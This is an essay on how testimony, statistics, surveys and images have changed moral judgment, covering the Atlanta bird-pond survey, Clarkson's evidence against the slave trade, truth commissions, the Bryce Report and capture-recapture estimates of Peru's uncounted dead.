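# How statistics, testimony, cost-benefit analysis and media changed moral judgment, and what an AI instrument would need

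## What moral instruments do and what unaided judgment misses

A moral instrument is a method or device that gives people morally relevant facts, comparisons or experiences they could not get through unaided observation and feeling. Examples include collections of testimony, estimates of uncounted deaths, poverty statistics, epidemiology, cost-benefit analysis and novels. People have repeatedly changed their moral judgments after learning from such instruments about harms they had missed. Some instruments misled their users, and the differences between good and bad ones matter again now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can gather and compare evidence of harm.

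Oilfield owners in the southwestern United States kept waste oil in open ponds, where migrating waterfowl landed and died. Someone standing at the edge of one pond might have seen a few carcasses. In his 2010 preface to Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues' *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), the economist William Desvousges recalls a newspaper article about these deaths. It reported that more birds had died in such ponds across the Central Flyway, one of the country's four main migration routes, than in the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* disaster, when a tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Alaskan waters. The spill happened in one place in front of cameras, but because the pond deaths came a few at a time over a wide area, only a count could show their scale.

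A count of this kind supplies facts about how many suffered, and other instruments may supply facts about how badly they suffered or who caused it. The newspaper article also compared a harm its readers knew about with one they did not. A photograph of a single oiled duck would instead change what people notice and feel, without telling them how common such cases are. Most instruments do more than one of these things, and each can go wrong separately. A count may be false, a comparison may use a poor scale, and people may feel strongly about a case that is unusual.

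### Two tests of unaided judgment

Psychologists and economists have found signs that people do not respond to harm in proportion to its size, so a bare report of the facts may not be enough. Scope neglect is the tendency to respond about equally to harms of very different size. Desvousges and his co-authors based a test of it on the pond problem.

In May and June 1991 recruiters in two shopping malls in and around Atlanta, Georgia, gave 1,205 adults a questionnaire about the ponds. Respondents read about a possible federal rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, at a cost that oil companies would pass on in higher prices. They then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions, in which the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively,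 and the median was $25 in every version. The mean was only a tenth higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant. In a companion survey of 1,607 people, respondents offered no more for a programme against all oil spills than for one against small spills alone.

The bird result has two weaknesses. Each version also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the flyway, from "much less than 1 percent" to "about 2 percent". A reader who went by the percentages saw three small shares. Since 2,000 birds are about 0.02 percent of the total, the wording hid most of the difference the experiment was about. The researchers also dropped 29 percent of the answers, including refusals to name a sum, zeros given in protest, and some very large bids, although they report that other ways of screening made no substantive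 difference.

Exxon paid for the work and stood to gain if such surveys looked unsound, because it expected the authorities to use one to set damages for the Alaskan spill. Kevin Boyle, a co-author, later wrote that the company had no influence on the choice of topics or the conduct of the studies, and Desvousges wrote that he had expected the survey to pass.

Other economists think better of the method, which is called contingent valuation. Carson, Flores and Meade concluded in *Contingent Valuation* (2001) that careful design and implementation can resolve many of its alleged problems. Looking back in 2010, Boyle still found it difficult to establish whether answers respond to the size of a harm. He said a likely reason was that each respondent in the bird study saw only one number, whereas a shopper sees the alternatives together. In at least one comparison, people's answers followed the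 size of a good more closely when a survey showed them several levels of it. This suggests that a number on its own means little to most people, and that an instrument can help simply by showing it beside another.

The evidence is much poorer for a second weakness, the identifiable victim effect, which is the reported tendency to give more to one named person than to a group described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture. Others read figures on hunger among millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.17.

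Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect. Among them, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures stayed low at $1.26. In a later experiment with 159 people, a group shown both the girl and the figures gave $1.43, compared with $2.38 for the girl alone and $1.14 for the figures alone. Small and colleagues argue that no correct value of a life exists, so the only fault is the inconsistency, not the larger gift. Participants who had read the lesson removed most of that inconsistency by giving less to Rokia.

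These experiments were small, with about thirty people in each group of the first one, and their main finding did not replicate. In 2024 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman published *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, which repeated and extended the work and found no empirical support for the effect. Identifying the victim explained practically none of the variation in people's responses, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3 percent. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt on its *Sympathy and callousness* page and classes this one as failed. Pooled estimates from the wider literature range from small to almost zero.

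Real fundraising also gives reason to doubt that people have a fixed preference for single victims. Meier's *Compassion for all* found that projects on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where visitors see many appeals at once, raised more money when the group of victims seemed larger. The case for moral instruments should therefore rest on the safer claims that people judge the size of a harm badly when they see it in isolation, and that they never learn of many harms.

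### Validity, reliability and calibration

An instrument that corrects unaided judgment needs checking too, and a kitchen thermometer shows what the checks involve. If three cooks push the probe into the same roast and all read 64 °C, the thermometer is reliable, meaning that different people get the same result when they use it on the same case. Validity is whether an instrument measures what its users take it to measure. If the tip of the probe is touching the hot pan, the three cooks agree about the temperature of the pan, and the middle of the roast may still be raw. When people call an instrument as a whole reliable, they usually mean that it is valid as well. Calibration means testing an instrument on cases whose answer people already know by other means. For example, the cook can put the probe into boiling water, which is 100 °C at sea level, and check the reading.

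Researchers have done some calibration of this sort on surveys of willingness to pay. In his 2010 foreword to Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle describes researchers who compared survey answers about strawberries with real cash sales and found no significant difference. With deer-hunting permits in Wisconsin, the survey answers were off by 25 and 33 percent in two trials and accurate in a third. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 comparisons between hypothetical and real payments and found that people typically overstated what they would pay, by a median of 35 percent.

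Nobody sells the survival of ducks in a distant flyway, so the bird survey's answers could not be checked against sales figures. Desvousges and his co-authors tested the answers for consistency instead. One test was whether answers rise with the size of the harm. Another was whether two ways of asking the question give the same result, and for oil spills they did not. When asked a yes-or-no question about paying $1,000 a year, 34 percent of people said yes, but only 3 percent of those who chose their own figure named $1,000 or more.

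Tests like these can expose a bad instrument even when nobody knows the right answer, but they are worse at confirming that an instrument is good. Two methods may agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement is evidence only if their errors are independent, meaning they have no common cause.

### No agreed moral reading

The severity of a harm is even harder to measure. Anyone can check a thermometer against boiling water, but there is no agreed moral reading to check a moral instrument against. Sales figures can't serve as that standard, because they show what people pay, and people may pay nothing to prevent a great wrong.

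Testing a moral instrument on settled cases is worthwhile, but a failure is more informative than a pass. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so an instrument that failed to indicate this would be hard to trust. A pass, however, confirms only that the instrument reproduces present opinion, and people most need an instrument where present opinion is mistaken. A slaveholding society that calibrated its instruments on its own settled cases would have built its error into them.

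One response is to limit instruments to non-moral facts and leave the moral step to the user. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, give an example that fits this view, though they do not argue for the restriction. A heart monitor shows that someone's heartbeat is irregular, and whoever sees the reading arguably acquires a duty to intervene if they can. The monitor measures only the heartbeat, and the duty follows from a principle the observer already held, that one should prevent a death where one can. This division is practical because engineers can calibrate a heart monitor, field workers can recount dead birds, and people who disagree about ethics can accept the same figures. But it leaves users to compare the harms without help, which the shoppers in Atlanta did very badly.

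### Tools that change moral concepts

The other response is that facts and values are not so separate, because tools also change moral concepts and what people pay attention to. Danaher and Sætra describe six mechanisms by which technology changes morality, grouped into three domains (decisions, relations and perception). They discuss changes in what people believe and do, and leave open whether moral truth itself ever changes.

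| Domain | What the technology changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The options people have | Ventilators can keep a body alive after the brain has stopped working, which preserves organs for donation |
| Decisions | The cost of a choice | Effective contraception cut the risk of unwanted pregnancy, and the taboo on sex outside marriage weakened |
| Relations | Who can form a relationship | Digital communication connects people who live far apart |
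| Relations | Burdens and expectations | Email and mobile phones lead colleagues to expect quick replies |
| Relations | The balance of power | Citizens can film police brutality, and governments can watch citizens |
| Perception | Information, mental models and metaphors | Ultrasound images present the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient |

Moral instruments belong mostly in the last row, although a phone that records police violence both gathers evidence and shifts power. The ultrasound case, which Danaher and Sætra take from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, shows why an accurate instrument need not bring agreement. People who already thought the foetus deserved protection probably became surer when they saw the images. Others could come to see the foetus as a patient on whom doctors might intervene, even by ending the pregnancy. A tool can also hide what was once obvious,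 as in Danaher and Sætra's example of the drone, which lets a person kill from far away. A change in moral perception therefore does not prove that it has improved.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, replied that the taxonomy leaves out the role of concepts. The ventilator created a new kind of patient, whose heart was still beating but whose brain had irreversibly stopped functioning. That physical state did not settle what anyone was allowed to do. The concept of brain death became more widely accepted after a Harvard Medical School committee reported on the question in 1968, and it came to justify disconnecting such patients and retrieving their organs. Hopster and colleagues call concepts "second-order mediators". The tool changes what people can do or see, and the concept they apply to the new situation shapes its moral implications.

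Hopster and colleagues distinguish three versions of their claim. The weakest is that concepts often mediate moral change. The moderate version is that they always do, because a moral change must alter how people apply concepts such as duty or permission. The strongest adds that every moral change requires a new or modified concept. Hopster and colleagues find the moderate version plausible but do not fully defend any of the three. The weakest version is enough to challenge a facts-only instrument, and the case of brain death supports it well. They also point out that familiar concepts can keep a morality stable when a new tool arrives.

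Before a new concept is established, people may not know what to think. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that this uncertainty helps explain why some technologies cause fierce controversy while others change habits quietly. Sometimes people cannot tell which of their moral concepts applies, they lack a concept that fits, or a descriptive word such as "dead" or "pregnant" takes on a new meaning.

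The last possibility is a reason not to limit instruments strictly to non-moral facts. An instrument that counts deaths needs a definition of death, and moral questions about treatment and donation helped to change that definition. But the second response only describes how tools and concepts change moral belief, and offers no test of whether a particular change was an improvement. The sensible course is to calibrate the facts wherever possible, which keeps part of the first response, and to state which categories the instrument uses so that people can dispute them.

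The bird survey had such a category. American law on oil spills makes companies pay for losses in "natural resource services", so the questionnaire asked what protecting the birds was worth to the respondent's household. Even an exact count of dead birds would not have shown whether a bird's death also matters for the bird's own sake, because the survey recorded only what the birds were worth to people.

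## Collecting testimony about hidden cruelty

Investigators collect testimony when people can't observe a harm for themselves, as they can by counting dead birds around an oil pond. In the 1780s, people in Britain could learn what happened on a slave ship off West Africa only from men who had sailed on one, and most of those men made their living from the trade or feared somebody who did. An investigator finds witnesses, takes their statements, checks them against other evidence, selects the ones worth using and publishes them. Opponents then try to discredit the evidence, mainly by questioning the witnesses.

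Thomas Clarkson collected testimony for the London committee that formed in 1787 to campaign against the British slave trade. The fullest account of this work is his own *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition* (1808), which he wrote as a campaigner some twenty years after the events. Historians have found exaggerations in it, and because he burned most of his private papers, some of his stories have no other source. The ship records he copied and the hearings at which his witnesses spoke are easier to check.

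### Finding people who would talk

In Bristol in 1787, Clarkson hoped retired slave captains would help him, since they knew the trade and seemed to have nothing more to gain from it. They avoided him in the street. His friends explained that one or two still owned shares in slave ships and the others were afraid of incriminating themselves.

Clarkson did better with ships' surgeons. Alexander Falconbridge, who had left the trade on principle after four voyages, agreed to speak publicly. Another surgeon, Gardiner, planned one more voyage to save enough to open a shop. Clarkson considered raising the money for him but dropped the idea because it would look like a bribe and make Gardiner's testimony worthless. Instead he asked Gardiner and a third surgeon, James Arnold, to keep journals at sea. Arnold brought his journal home. Gardiner died on the African coast, and Clarkson heard that the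 people who found his journal had buried it with him.

On a tour of southern England in 1788, Clarkson travelled more than 1,600 miles and spoke to 47 people who could have helped, but persuaded only nine to testify. Many of those who depended on the government for a living or a promotion held back because they knew that the Lord Chancellor opposed abolition. The nine who agreed were not a fair sample, since they may have seen worse things than the others or cared more about what they saw. Witnesses like these could establish that a kind of cruelty happened, but not how often.

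Sometimes, though, the dispute was about whether a thing had happened at all. Fleets of armed canoes went up the rivers at Bonny and Calabar, in what is now Nigeria, and came back a week or two later with hundreds of captives. Traders said that the crews bought these people at fairs and carried weapons only to resist unfair tolls. A friend told Clarkson that he had once met a sailor who had been on such a trip, but he didn't know the man's name or ship. In 1790 Clarkson boarded more than 300 laid-up warships between Deptford and Plymouth before he found the sailor, Isaac Parker, who had gone up the Calabar twice. On the first trip the crews hid under the bushes by day, entered a village at night and seized 45 people. Parker's account disproved the claim that the canoes only went to market, though two trips could not show that every captive came from a raid.

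### Taking statements and checking them

At first Clarkson wrote while people talked, and the sight of pen and ink drove many of them away. He had drawn up 145 questions in six groups, ranging from the products of Africa to the treatment of seamen. So he learned them by heart, held what seemed like an ordinary conversation and wrote down the answers afterwards. The committee also printed the questions and posted them to supporters, who could examine people in their own towns. Giving different interviewers the same questions was an early attempt at reliability. The drawback of Clarkson's own method was that he recorded what he remembered of a conversation, not the speaker's exact words.

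The case of Peter Green, the steward of a Liverpool slave ship, shows how Clarkson checked a story. An officer in Bristol told him that Green had been murdered on board while the ship lay at Bonny. Falconbridge had heard much the same from African traders there. In Liverpool, Clarkson found the ship's muster roll, the official list of its crew, which recorded Green's death on 19 September 1786. Weeks later, a seaman named George Ormond came to complain about his own treatment on the same ship. He said that the captain and two mates had flogged Green for two and a half hours, and that a sailor had found him dead in a boat the next morning. The roll confirmed that Ormond had served on the voyage and had left the ship in the West Indies when he said he had.

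But another member of the crew had already told Clarkson that he remembered nothing of the kind. Ormond invited this man to a public house while Clarkson listened from a dark room next door. The man was about to sail again under the same captain and had been promised a promotion, but he thought the conversation was private and said that if Green was not murdered, "no man ever was". This comes close to an admission against interest, which is evidence from people it damages, who therefore had no motive to invent it. A London magistrate later questioned Ormond and a second eyewitness separately and thought the case was strong. By then the ship had sailed, and no trial took place.

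Clarkson also noticed when two witnesses were describing the same events. Falconbridge's stories of brutality towards seamen were so like Arnold's that Clarkson was surprised, and he compared the names of the victims. They matched, and he realised that both surgeons had served on the same ship, the *Alexander*. Their agreement was good evidence about that voyage, since each man had been there, but it was not evidence about other ships.

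Objects were useful evidence where witnesses might exaggerate. Clarkson went into a Liverpool shop and bought handcuffs, leg shackles, a thumbscrew and a device for forcing open a patient's jaws. The shopkeeper explained that slavers used the jaw device on captives who refused to eat because they wanted to die. Merchants were telling the public that Africans travelled in comfort, and Clarkson reasoned that nobody would need to chain willing passengers. The tools were not evidence of how often captains used them, but their open sale was hard to reconcile with the merchants' account.

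### Deaths in the muster rolls

Clarkson's best evidence about frequency came from the muster rolls. Discovering Bristol, a local history website, explains that officials used them to work out what each man owed to a hospital fund for sailors. The clerks therefore had no reason to make the slave trade look bad. *Maritime Bristol in the Slave-Trade Era* (2024) warns that captains were sometimes careless about their entries, so the early rolls are not always reliable about where seamen came from. But the payments do show how many died, deserted or left the ship abroad.

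Clarkson also used the rolls to compare the slave trade with other trades. When the Earl of Sandwich told the House of Lords that the Newfoundland trade was as deadly for seamen as the slave trade, Clarkson went to Dartmouth and looked at the rolls for 1769 to 1772. About two men had died for every 24 ships. He concluded that two slave ships would lose more seamen than 83 ships bound for Newfoundland. The true gap was probably wider. Falconbridge told him that many sick seamen left the slave ships in the West Indies and died there, and the rolls did not list them as dead. William Pitt, the prime minister, had doubted that the slave trade was so destructive. After going through more than a hundred pages of copied names, he told Clarkson that he no longer doubted it.

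In a footnote to his account of Liverpool in 1787, Clarkson writes that he had obtained "the names of more than 20,000 seamen, in different voyages", and knew what had become of each. He was counting entries in these rolls, and a man who made several voyages could appear more than once. Wisbech Museum, in Clarkson's home town, credits him with interviewing 20,000 sailors, and the decorative arts publisher Chipstone repeats the figure, which likely comes from this count. Interviewing that many people during his five-month tour would have meant more than 130 a day. The count is better evidence than interviews would have been, because anyone could check it against the rolls.

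The rolls recorded the deaths of British crews but did not list the captives, whose suffering was the main reason for the campaign. Clarkson chose this evidence deliberately because members of Parliament thought of merchant ships as a training ground for the navy. According to Discovering Bristol's *Thomas Clarkson in Bristol*, his findings gave the campaign a second aim of protecting sailors. Even an accurate count can direct attention to the victims the audience already cares about.

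### Cross-examination and the Abstract

In 1788 a committee of the Privy Council, the king's formal body of advisers, began hearing witnesses. Clarkson had hoped to call Robert Norris, a former slave captain. In Liverpool Norris had told him that Africans kidnapped one another to supply the ships, and had even dictated clauses for a law to end the trade. But Norris came as a delegate of the Liverpool merchants, and he and his colleagues denied that kidnapping took place. He also said that the king of Dahomey, in present-day Benin, killed at least a thousand of his own people every year, which implied that slave ships rescued Africans from something worse.

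For about a month many of the councillors believed this. Then they questioned William Devaynes, a member of Parliament who had been in Africa and whom Norris had named in support of his account. They concluded from his answers that Norris had probably seen a religious ceremony at which about sixty people died. Devaynes also said that kidnapping was common. The Liverpool delegates had damaged their own case by admitting that African sellers killed captives whom the traders refused to buy. Norris himself had once turned some prisoners away after the king told him they would die.

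The slave traders' supporters in the House of Commons complained that the Privy Council's evidence was one-sided, rested on hearsay and had not been cross-examined. Pitt replied that the report named its living witnesses, so anyone who doubted them could question them again. The traders won a new hearing in 1789, and Clarkson reports that they took 28 days to present eleven witnesses. Of sixteen abolitionist witnesses whom the Privy Council had not had time to hear, one died and eight went to sea in the meantime. When the abolitionists' turn came in 1790, Norris testified again. Clarkson then had to repeat his Liverpool conversations with Norris under cross-examination, with Norris in the room. The right to question witnesses helps test evidence, but a party with money can also use it to prolong a hearing until the other side's witnesses are no longer available.

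Few members of Parliament would read the full transcripts, so in 1791 the abolitionists published a short version, *An Abstract of the Evidence delivered before a Select Committee*. The National Maritime Museum's copy comes from Edinburgh and has a plan of a slave ship attached. The abolitionists included only evidence given for their side and disclosed this in the book's full title. Readers who suspected unfair selection could check the official record, which contained evidence from both sides.

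According to the contents list of the 1839 edition of Clarkson, the Commons then rejected abolition in 1791, voted the next year to end the trade from 1796, and did not pass an abolition law until 1807. Good testimony was therefore not enough. In the debates, several opponents hardly disputed the cruelty and argued instead that abolition would ruin London and Liverpool. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson traces this kind of resistance to the way power distorts moral thinking.

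### The plan of the *Brookes*

The attached drawing shows rows of people packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. A committee in Plymouth had the idea for the drawing, and the London committee developed it in 1789. A naval officer, Captain Parrey, had measured several Liverpool slave ships for the government. The London committee chose the first ship on his list so that nobody could accuse it of picking the worst.

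It then allotted each man a space six feet long and sixteen inches wide, with slightly less for women and children, and drew as many people as would fit, which was 450. A 1788 law meant to reduce crowding allowed the ship 454. On an earlier voyage the ship had carried 609, about a third more than the drawing shows. The artist also left out the tubs and the posts that held up the platforms, which took up room on the real ship.

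The picture was effective because it erred in the traders' favor, so a critic who checked the measurements would find that conditions had been worse. While campaigning in Paris, Clarkson sent to England for more than a thousand copies to hand out. The politician Mirabeau had a model of the ship built and kept it in his dining room. The Bishop of Chartres told Clarkson that he had not believed all the stories about the trade until he saw the picture, and that afterwards none seemed too barbarous to believe.

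The bishop's second thought was an understandable mistake. The plan proved that the ships were crowded, but it did not prove any particular murder. A person who has just learned that one incredible thing is true may stop checking the next one. Clarkson felt the same temptation, but he checked Peter Green's case against the muster roll.

### Slaveholders as witnesses

The people in the drawing are small identical figures, and the hearings gave them little chance to speak for themselves. Clarkson had copies of sworn statements by two African survivors of a massacre at Calabar in 1767, but the witnesses he took to Parliament were mainly surgeons, sailors, officers and travellers. American abolitionists went further and built a case largely from slaveholders' own words.

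*American Slavery As It Is* (1839) presented personal narratives and general testimony alongside chapters on privation and punishment. Theodore Weld compiled the book with his wife, Angelina Grimké, and her sister Sarah. The sisters came from South Carolina and, according to Prince's summary of the book, had given up their aristocratic position to become activists. The three searched more than 20,000 copies of Southern newspapers. Their most damaging finds were advertisements for people who had escaped. In one, from a North Carolina paper of 1838, Micajah Ricks described a woman who had fled with two children. He wrote that he had burned her face with a hot iron a few days before she fled, and that "I tried to make the letter M."

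Ricks could hardly call this abolitionist slander, because he had paid to print the description himself and needed it to be accurate so that readers would recognise her. He also evidently expected no trouble from his neighbours for printing it, which suggests that they tolerated such treatment. The compilers gave names and places, and invited doubters to read the newspapers at the American Anti-Slavery Society's office in New York.

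Advertisements of this kind are unwitting admissions against interest, which makes them strong evidence that an injury occurred. They are weaker evidence of how common such injuries were, because the compilers looked for the worst cases and did not calculate what share of all the advertisements mentioned scars or brands.

The method also had a moral drawback. Ricks's notice gives the position of a burn, but the woman he burned could have explained why he did it, where she was taking the children and what she expected to happen if he caught her. The book did include some testimony from formerly enslaved people, but its compilers had a recent reason for caution. In 1838 the Society had published the narrative of James Williams, a fugitive from Alabama, then withdrew it after an Alabama editor disputed its names and places. In a new edition published in 2013, the historian Hank Trent traced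 Williams through the archives and concluded that he really had been enslaved in Alabama and had disguised his identity. Fugitives had good reasons to change names, but the changes in Williams's narrative were treated as proof that he was lying.

Such witnesses suffered, in part, what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) she defines it as the wrong a hearer does by giving a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves because of prejudice. An honest mistake about someone's reliability does not count. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man, despite clear evidence of his innocence. The jury wrongs him as a person capable of knowing things and telling others, and it also gets the facts wrong. The slave states wrote the same error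 into law, generally barring black people from testifying against white people in court.

Fricker concentrates on speakers who receive too little credibility. José Medina replied in 2011 that credibility is comparative, so giving some speakers too much of it is part of the same injustice. The Privy Council's conduct supports his argument. For a month the councillors too readily believed Norris, a Liverpool merchant, and they doubted Falconbridge as a result.

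Weld and the Grimkés avoided their readers' prejudice by quoting people those readers already trusted. This was probably the right choice for a book that had to persuade white Northerners in 1839. But it left the prejudice in place, and it made the book much less likely to include harms that slaveholders never wrote down or did not regard as harms.

Ida B. Wells, a black journalist from Memphis, used the same kind of source more rigorously. A mob lynched three of her friends in 1892, and another wrecked her newspaper's office after she wrote that many rape accusations against black men were false. Defenders of lynching said that it punished rape. Wells checked this claim against lists of lynchings that the *Chicago Tribune*, a white-owned paper, had compiled from news reports. In *Southern Horrors* (1892), she pointed out that of the 728 black victims on those lists, only about a third had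 been accused of rape. In *A Red Record* (1895), she explained that she used white men's own records so that the murderers would be condemned "out of their own mouths".

The figures refuted the excuse even if every accusation was true. Wells also argued that many of the accusations were false. An admission against interest is good evidence only for the part that damages the speaker. Newspapers that freely admitted a killing had every reason to repeat the mob's justification for it, so she used other evidence to challenge the accusations. After a crowd in Texarkana burned Edward Coy alive, for example, she cited an investigation by the lawyer Albion Tourgée, who reported that Coy's accuser had been in a relationship with him for more than a year and had accused him under threat.

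### A standard form for 21,000 statements

Clarkson worked largely alone, and Wells had a small newspaper, which she later lost. By the late twentieth century, governments were setting up truth commissions to collect testimony about past abuses on a much larger scale. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which began its hearings in 1996, covered killings, torture, abduction and severe ill-treatment between 1960 and 1994. It took about 21,000 statements from victims and their relatives, many of whom the apartheid courts and police had ignored. Only about one in ten of those who gave statements also spoke at a public hearing.

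Statement-takers across the country filled in the same form. Data processors then broke each account into separate acts, sorted them into fixed categories and entered them in a database, so one statement could produce records of several victims and violations. Investigators looked for corroboration in court files, hospital and prison records, death certificates and newspapers. In most cases they sought only to confirm that the event had happened and that the person was a victim. They fully investigated who was responsible in only a minority of cases. The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities (whether a claim was more likely true than not), a lower standard than a criminal court requires.

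Critics objected to this system for opposite reasons. In *The Truth about the Truth Commission* (1999), Anthea Jeffery objected that the commission relied heavily on hearsay and on statements untested by cross-examination. The anthropologist Richard Wilson thought the system had become too rigid. In *The Politics of Truth and Reconciliation in South Africa* (2001), he describes how staff revised the form until it was closer to a questionnaire than a story. A worker who processed the data told him that this had destroyed the meaning of what witnesses said. Both criticisms have force. A fixed form makes 21,000 accounts comparable, and commissions in Guatemala and Peru used data of this kind to estimate total deaths, but it also makes it hard for witnesses to report harms that the form has no box for.

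Unlike Clarkson, the commission could offer perpetrators amnesty if they disclosed everything they had done, and more than 7,000 applied. Their confessions were partly self-serving, since confessing could save them from prison and they had to show a political motive to qualify. Some were still easy to verify. Security policemen who had abducted and shot Phila Ndwandwe, a commander in the African National Congress's armed wing, led investigators to her grave in 1997. Her family had not known what had become of her since 1988.

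### The Bryce Report

Britain's best-known failure with testimony involved crimes that were largely real. In August 1914 the German army invaded Belgium, and refugees brought accounts of massacres to England. The government appointed a committee under Viscount Bryce, a respected historian and former ambassador to Washington, to examine the evidence. The committee published its report in May 1915, a few days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, and translations appeared in about thirty languages.

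The committee had about 1,200 statements, mostly from Belgian refugees. A team of barristers had taken them but had no power to put anyone under oath. The committee members did not question any witnesses themselves. In 1979 the historian Trevor Wilson showed that one member, Harold Cox, had been uneasy about this and had wanted to re-examine some of the witnesses. The report withheld the witnesses' names because many had relatives under German occupation, but this also prevented outsiders from checking their accounts. The original statements later went missing.

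The Bryce committee printed stories of severed hands and of a soldier at Malines who carried a small child away on his bayonet, singing. Later researchers could not substantiate the most lurid stories. The committee had no checks on them comparable to the ones Clarkson made when he heard about slavers' plans for two tiny ships. He doubted that story because it seemed too bad to be true, and believed it only after measuring the ships, asking the builder and finding their papers at the custom house. The committee did have one strong source, the diaries of captured German soldiers, some of whom recorded shooting civilians and burning villages.

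After the war many people in Britain and America wrongly decided that propagandists had invented the atrocities, a view that Arthur Ponsonby's *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928) did much to spread. John Horne and Alan Kramer went through Belgian, French and German records for *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001) and found that German troops had deliberately killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France between August and October 1914, including 674 at Dinant, most of them in a single day. The soldiers believed that civilian snipers were attacking them, which Horne and Kramer found was almost entirely a delusion. They also found that the stories of children with severed hands were a myth. Many of the details that people remembered best from the report were wrong, though it had correctly described the massacres.

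The mistake had consequences in the next war. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised against publicly endorsing Polish reports that the Germans were killing people in gas chambers. The reports reminded him of a false story from the First World War that the Germans boiled down corpses for fat. That story was not in the Bryce Report, but he noted that it had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes as propaganda. Later that month the British and American governments removed the reference to gas chambers from their declaration on German crimes in Poland before publishing it.

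## Estimating deaths that nobody recorded

A truth commission can take thousands of statements and still miss most of the dead, because some witnesses live far from any office, some are afraid to speak, and some attacks leave nobody alive to report them. The length of a list of reported killings therefore depends on how likely killings were to be reported, as well as on how many occurred. If one province has twice as many names on the list as another, twice as many people may have been killed there, or a nearby human rights office may have made killings easier to report.

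Peru's records show how badly this can mislead. Between 1980 and 2000 the Peruvian state fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. People who testified to Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission attributed slightly less than half of the deaths they reported to the Shining Path. In other organisations' records, all the non-state groups together accounted for only 5 to 16 percent (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003, *How many Peruvians have died?*). Human rights groups had concentrated on the state because it had signed treaties binding it to respect human rights, and because the families who came to them mostly had complaints against soldiers and police. The records could all be accurate and still lead to opposite conclusions about who did most of the killing.

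### Working from the overlap

Capture-recapture estimates an unknown total from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists. Biologists devised it to count animals. Johannes Petersen used the idea on fish in 1896, and Frederick Lincoln worked it out again in 1930 to estimate the number of ducks in North America.

Suppose a church has the names of n1 people who died in a war, a newspaper has n2 names, and m names are on both lists. The total number of deaths, N, is unknown. If the newspaper was no more likely to hear of a death because the church knew about it, then the church's share of the newspaper's names should be about the same as its share of all deaths:

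m / n2 = n1 / N, and so N = n1 × n2 / m

Say the church's list has 400 names, the newspaper's has 300, and 60 names are on both. The church's list includes 60 of the newspaper's 300 names, or one in five. If it also includes one in five of all deaths, its 400 names are a fifth of the total, and 2,000 people died. The two lists together name only 640 people (400 + 300 − 60), so the other 1,360 are on neither.

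The result depends heavily on m, often the smallest of the three numbers. With 50 shared names instead of 60, the estimate would be 2,400. It also depends on four assumptions, and when one fails, researchers can often predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population: both lists draw on the same deaths | Each list also covers months or districts that the other leaves out | Too high |
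| Correct matching | Clerks miss a match because of a spelling difference | Too high |
| | Clerks merge two people who have the same name | Too low |
| Independent lists | One organisation sends families on to the other | Too low |
| | Families who have told one organisation see no need to tell the other | Too high |
| Equal chances of being listed | Both organisations work mainly in towns | Too low |
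| | One works mainly in towns and the other mainly in villages | Too high |

In a war, some deaths are usually more likely to be recorded than others. Imagine that 1,000 people die in a town and 1,000 in the hills, and that each organisation hears of half the deaths in town but only a tenth of those in the hills. Each list then has 600 names, about 260 of them shared, and the formula gives 1,385 deaths instead of 2,000. Estimating the town and the hills separately, which statisticians call stratification, gives the correct figure of 1,000 for each. But the hill estimate rests on only ten shared names, and if chance had made it five, that estimate would have doubled.

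Two lists alone can't show whether they are independent. With a third list, researchers can count how many of the people on it appear on both of the other lists, on only one, or on neither. In Peru, human rights organisations had listed 5,483 killings by the state. The truth commission had also recorded 51 percent of those that were in the public ombudsman's files, but only 20 percent of those that were not. The commission and the ombudsman evidently tended to hear about the same deaths, so an estimate from their two lists alone would have been too low. With three lists, a statistical model can include a term to correct for this connection. The model still has to assume that the same pattern holds among people on no list, which the lists can't confirm.

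### Peru's missing dead

Peru's commission received reports of about 24,000 people dead or disappeared, 18,397 of them with full names. Ball and colleagues combined the fully named cases with five other databases and grouped them into three lists. Two teams separately matched records of the same person, using a table of variant spellings for Quechua surnames such as Llanque and Yanque. The teams agreed on 94 percent of their decisions. After matching, the lists contained 24,692 different people.

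The researchers used the overlaps to estimate that 69,280 people had died, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 61,007 to 77,552. Earlier figures had ranged from about 23,000 to 35,000. Most of the dead were poor people in remote rural areas, which Ball and colleagues suggest is why people in the capital had noticed so little. The estimate also changed which of the two main perpetrators was thought to have killed more people.

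| Responsible | Named deaths | On more than one list | Estimated deaths | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 11,564 | 3,505 | 20,458 | 17,023–23,893 |
| Shining Path | 9,243 | 189 | 31,331 | 24,823–37,840 |
| Others or unknown | 3,885 | 127 | 15,967 | 11,858–20,076 |

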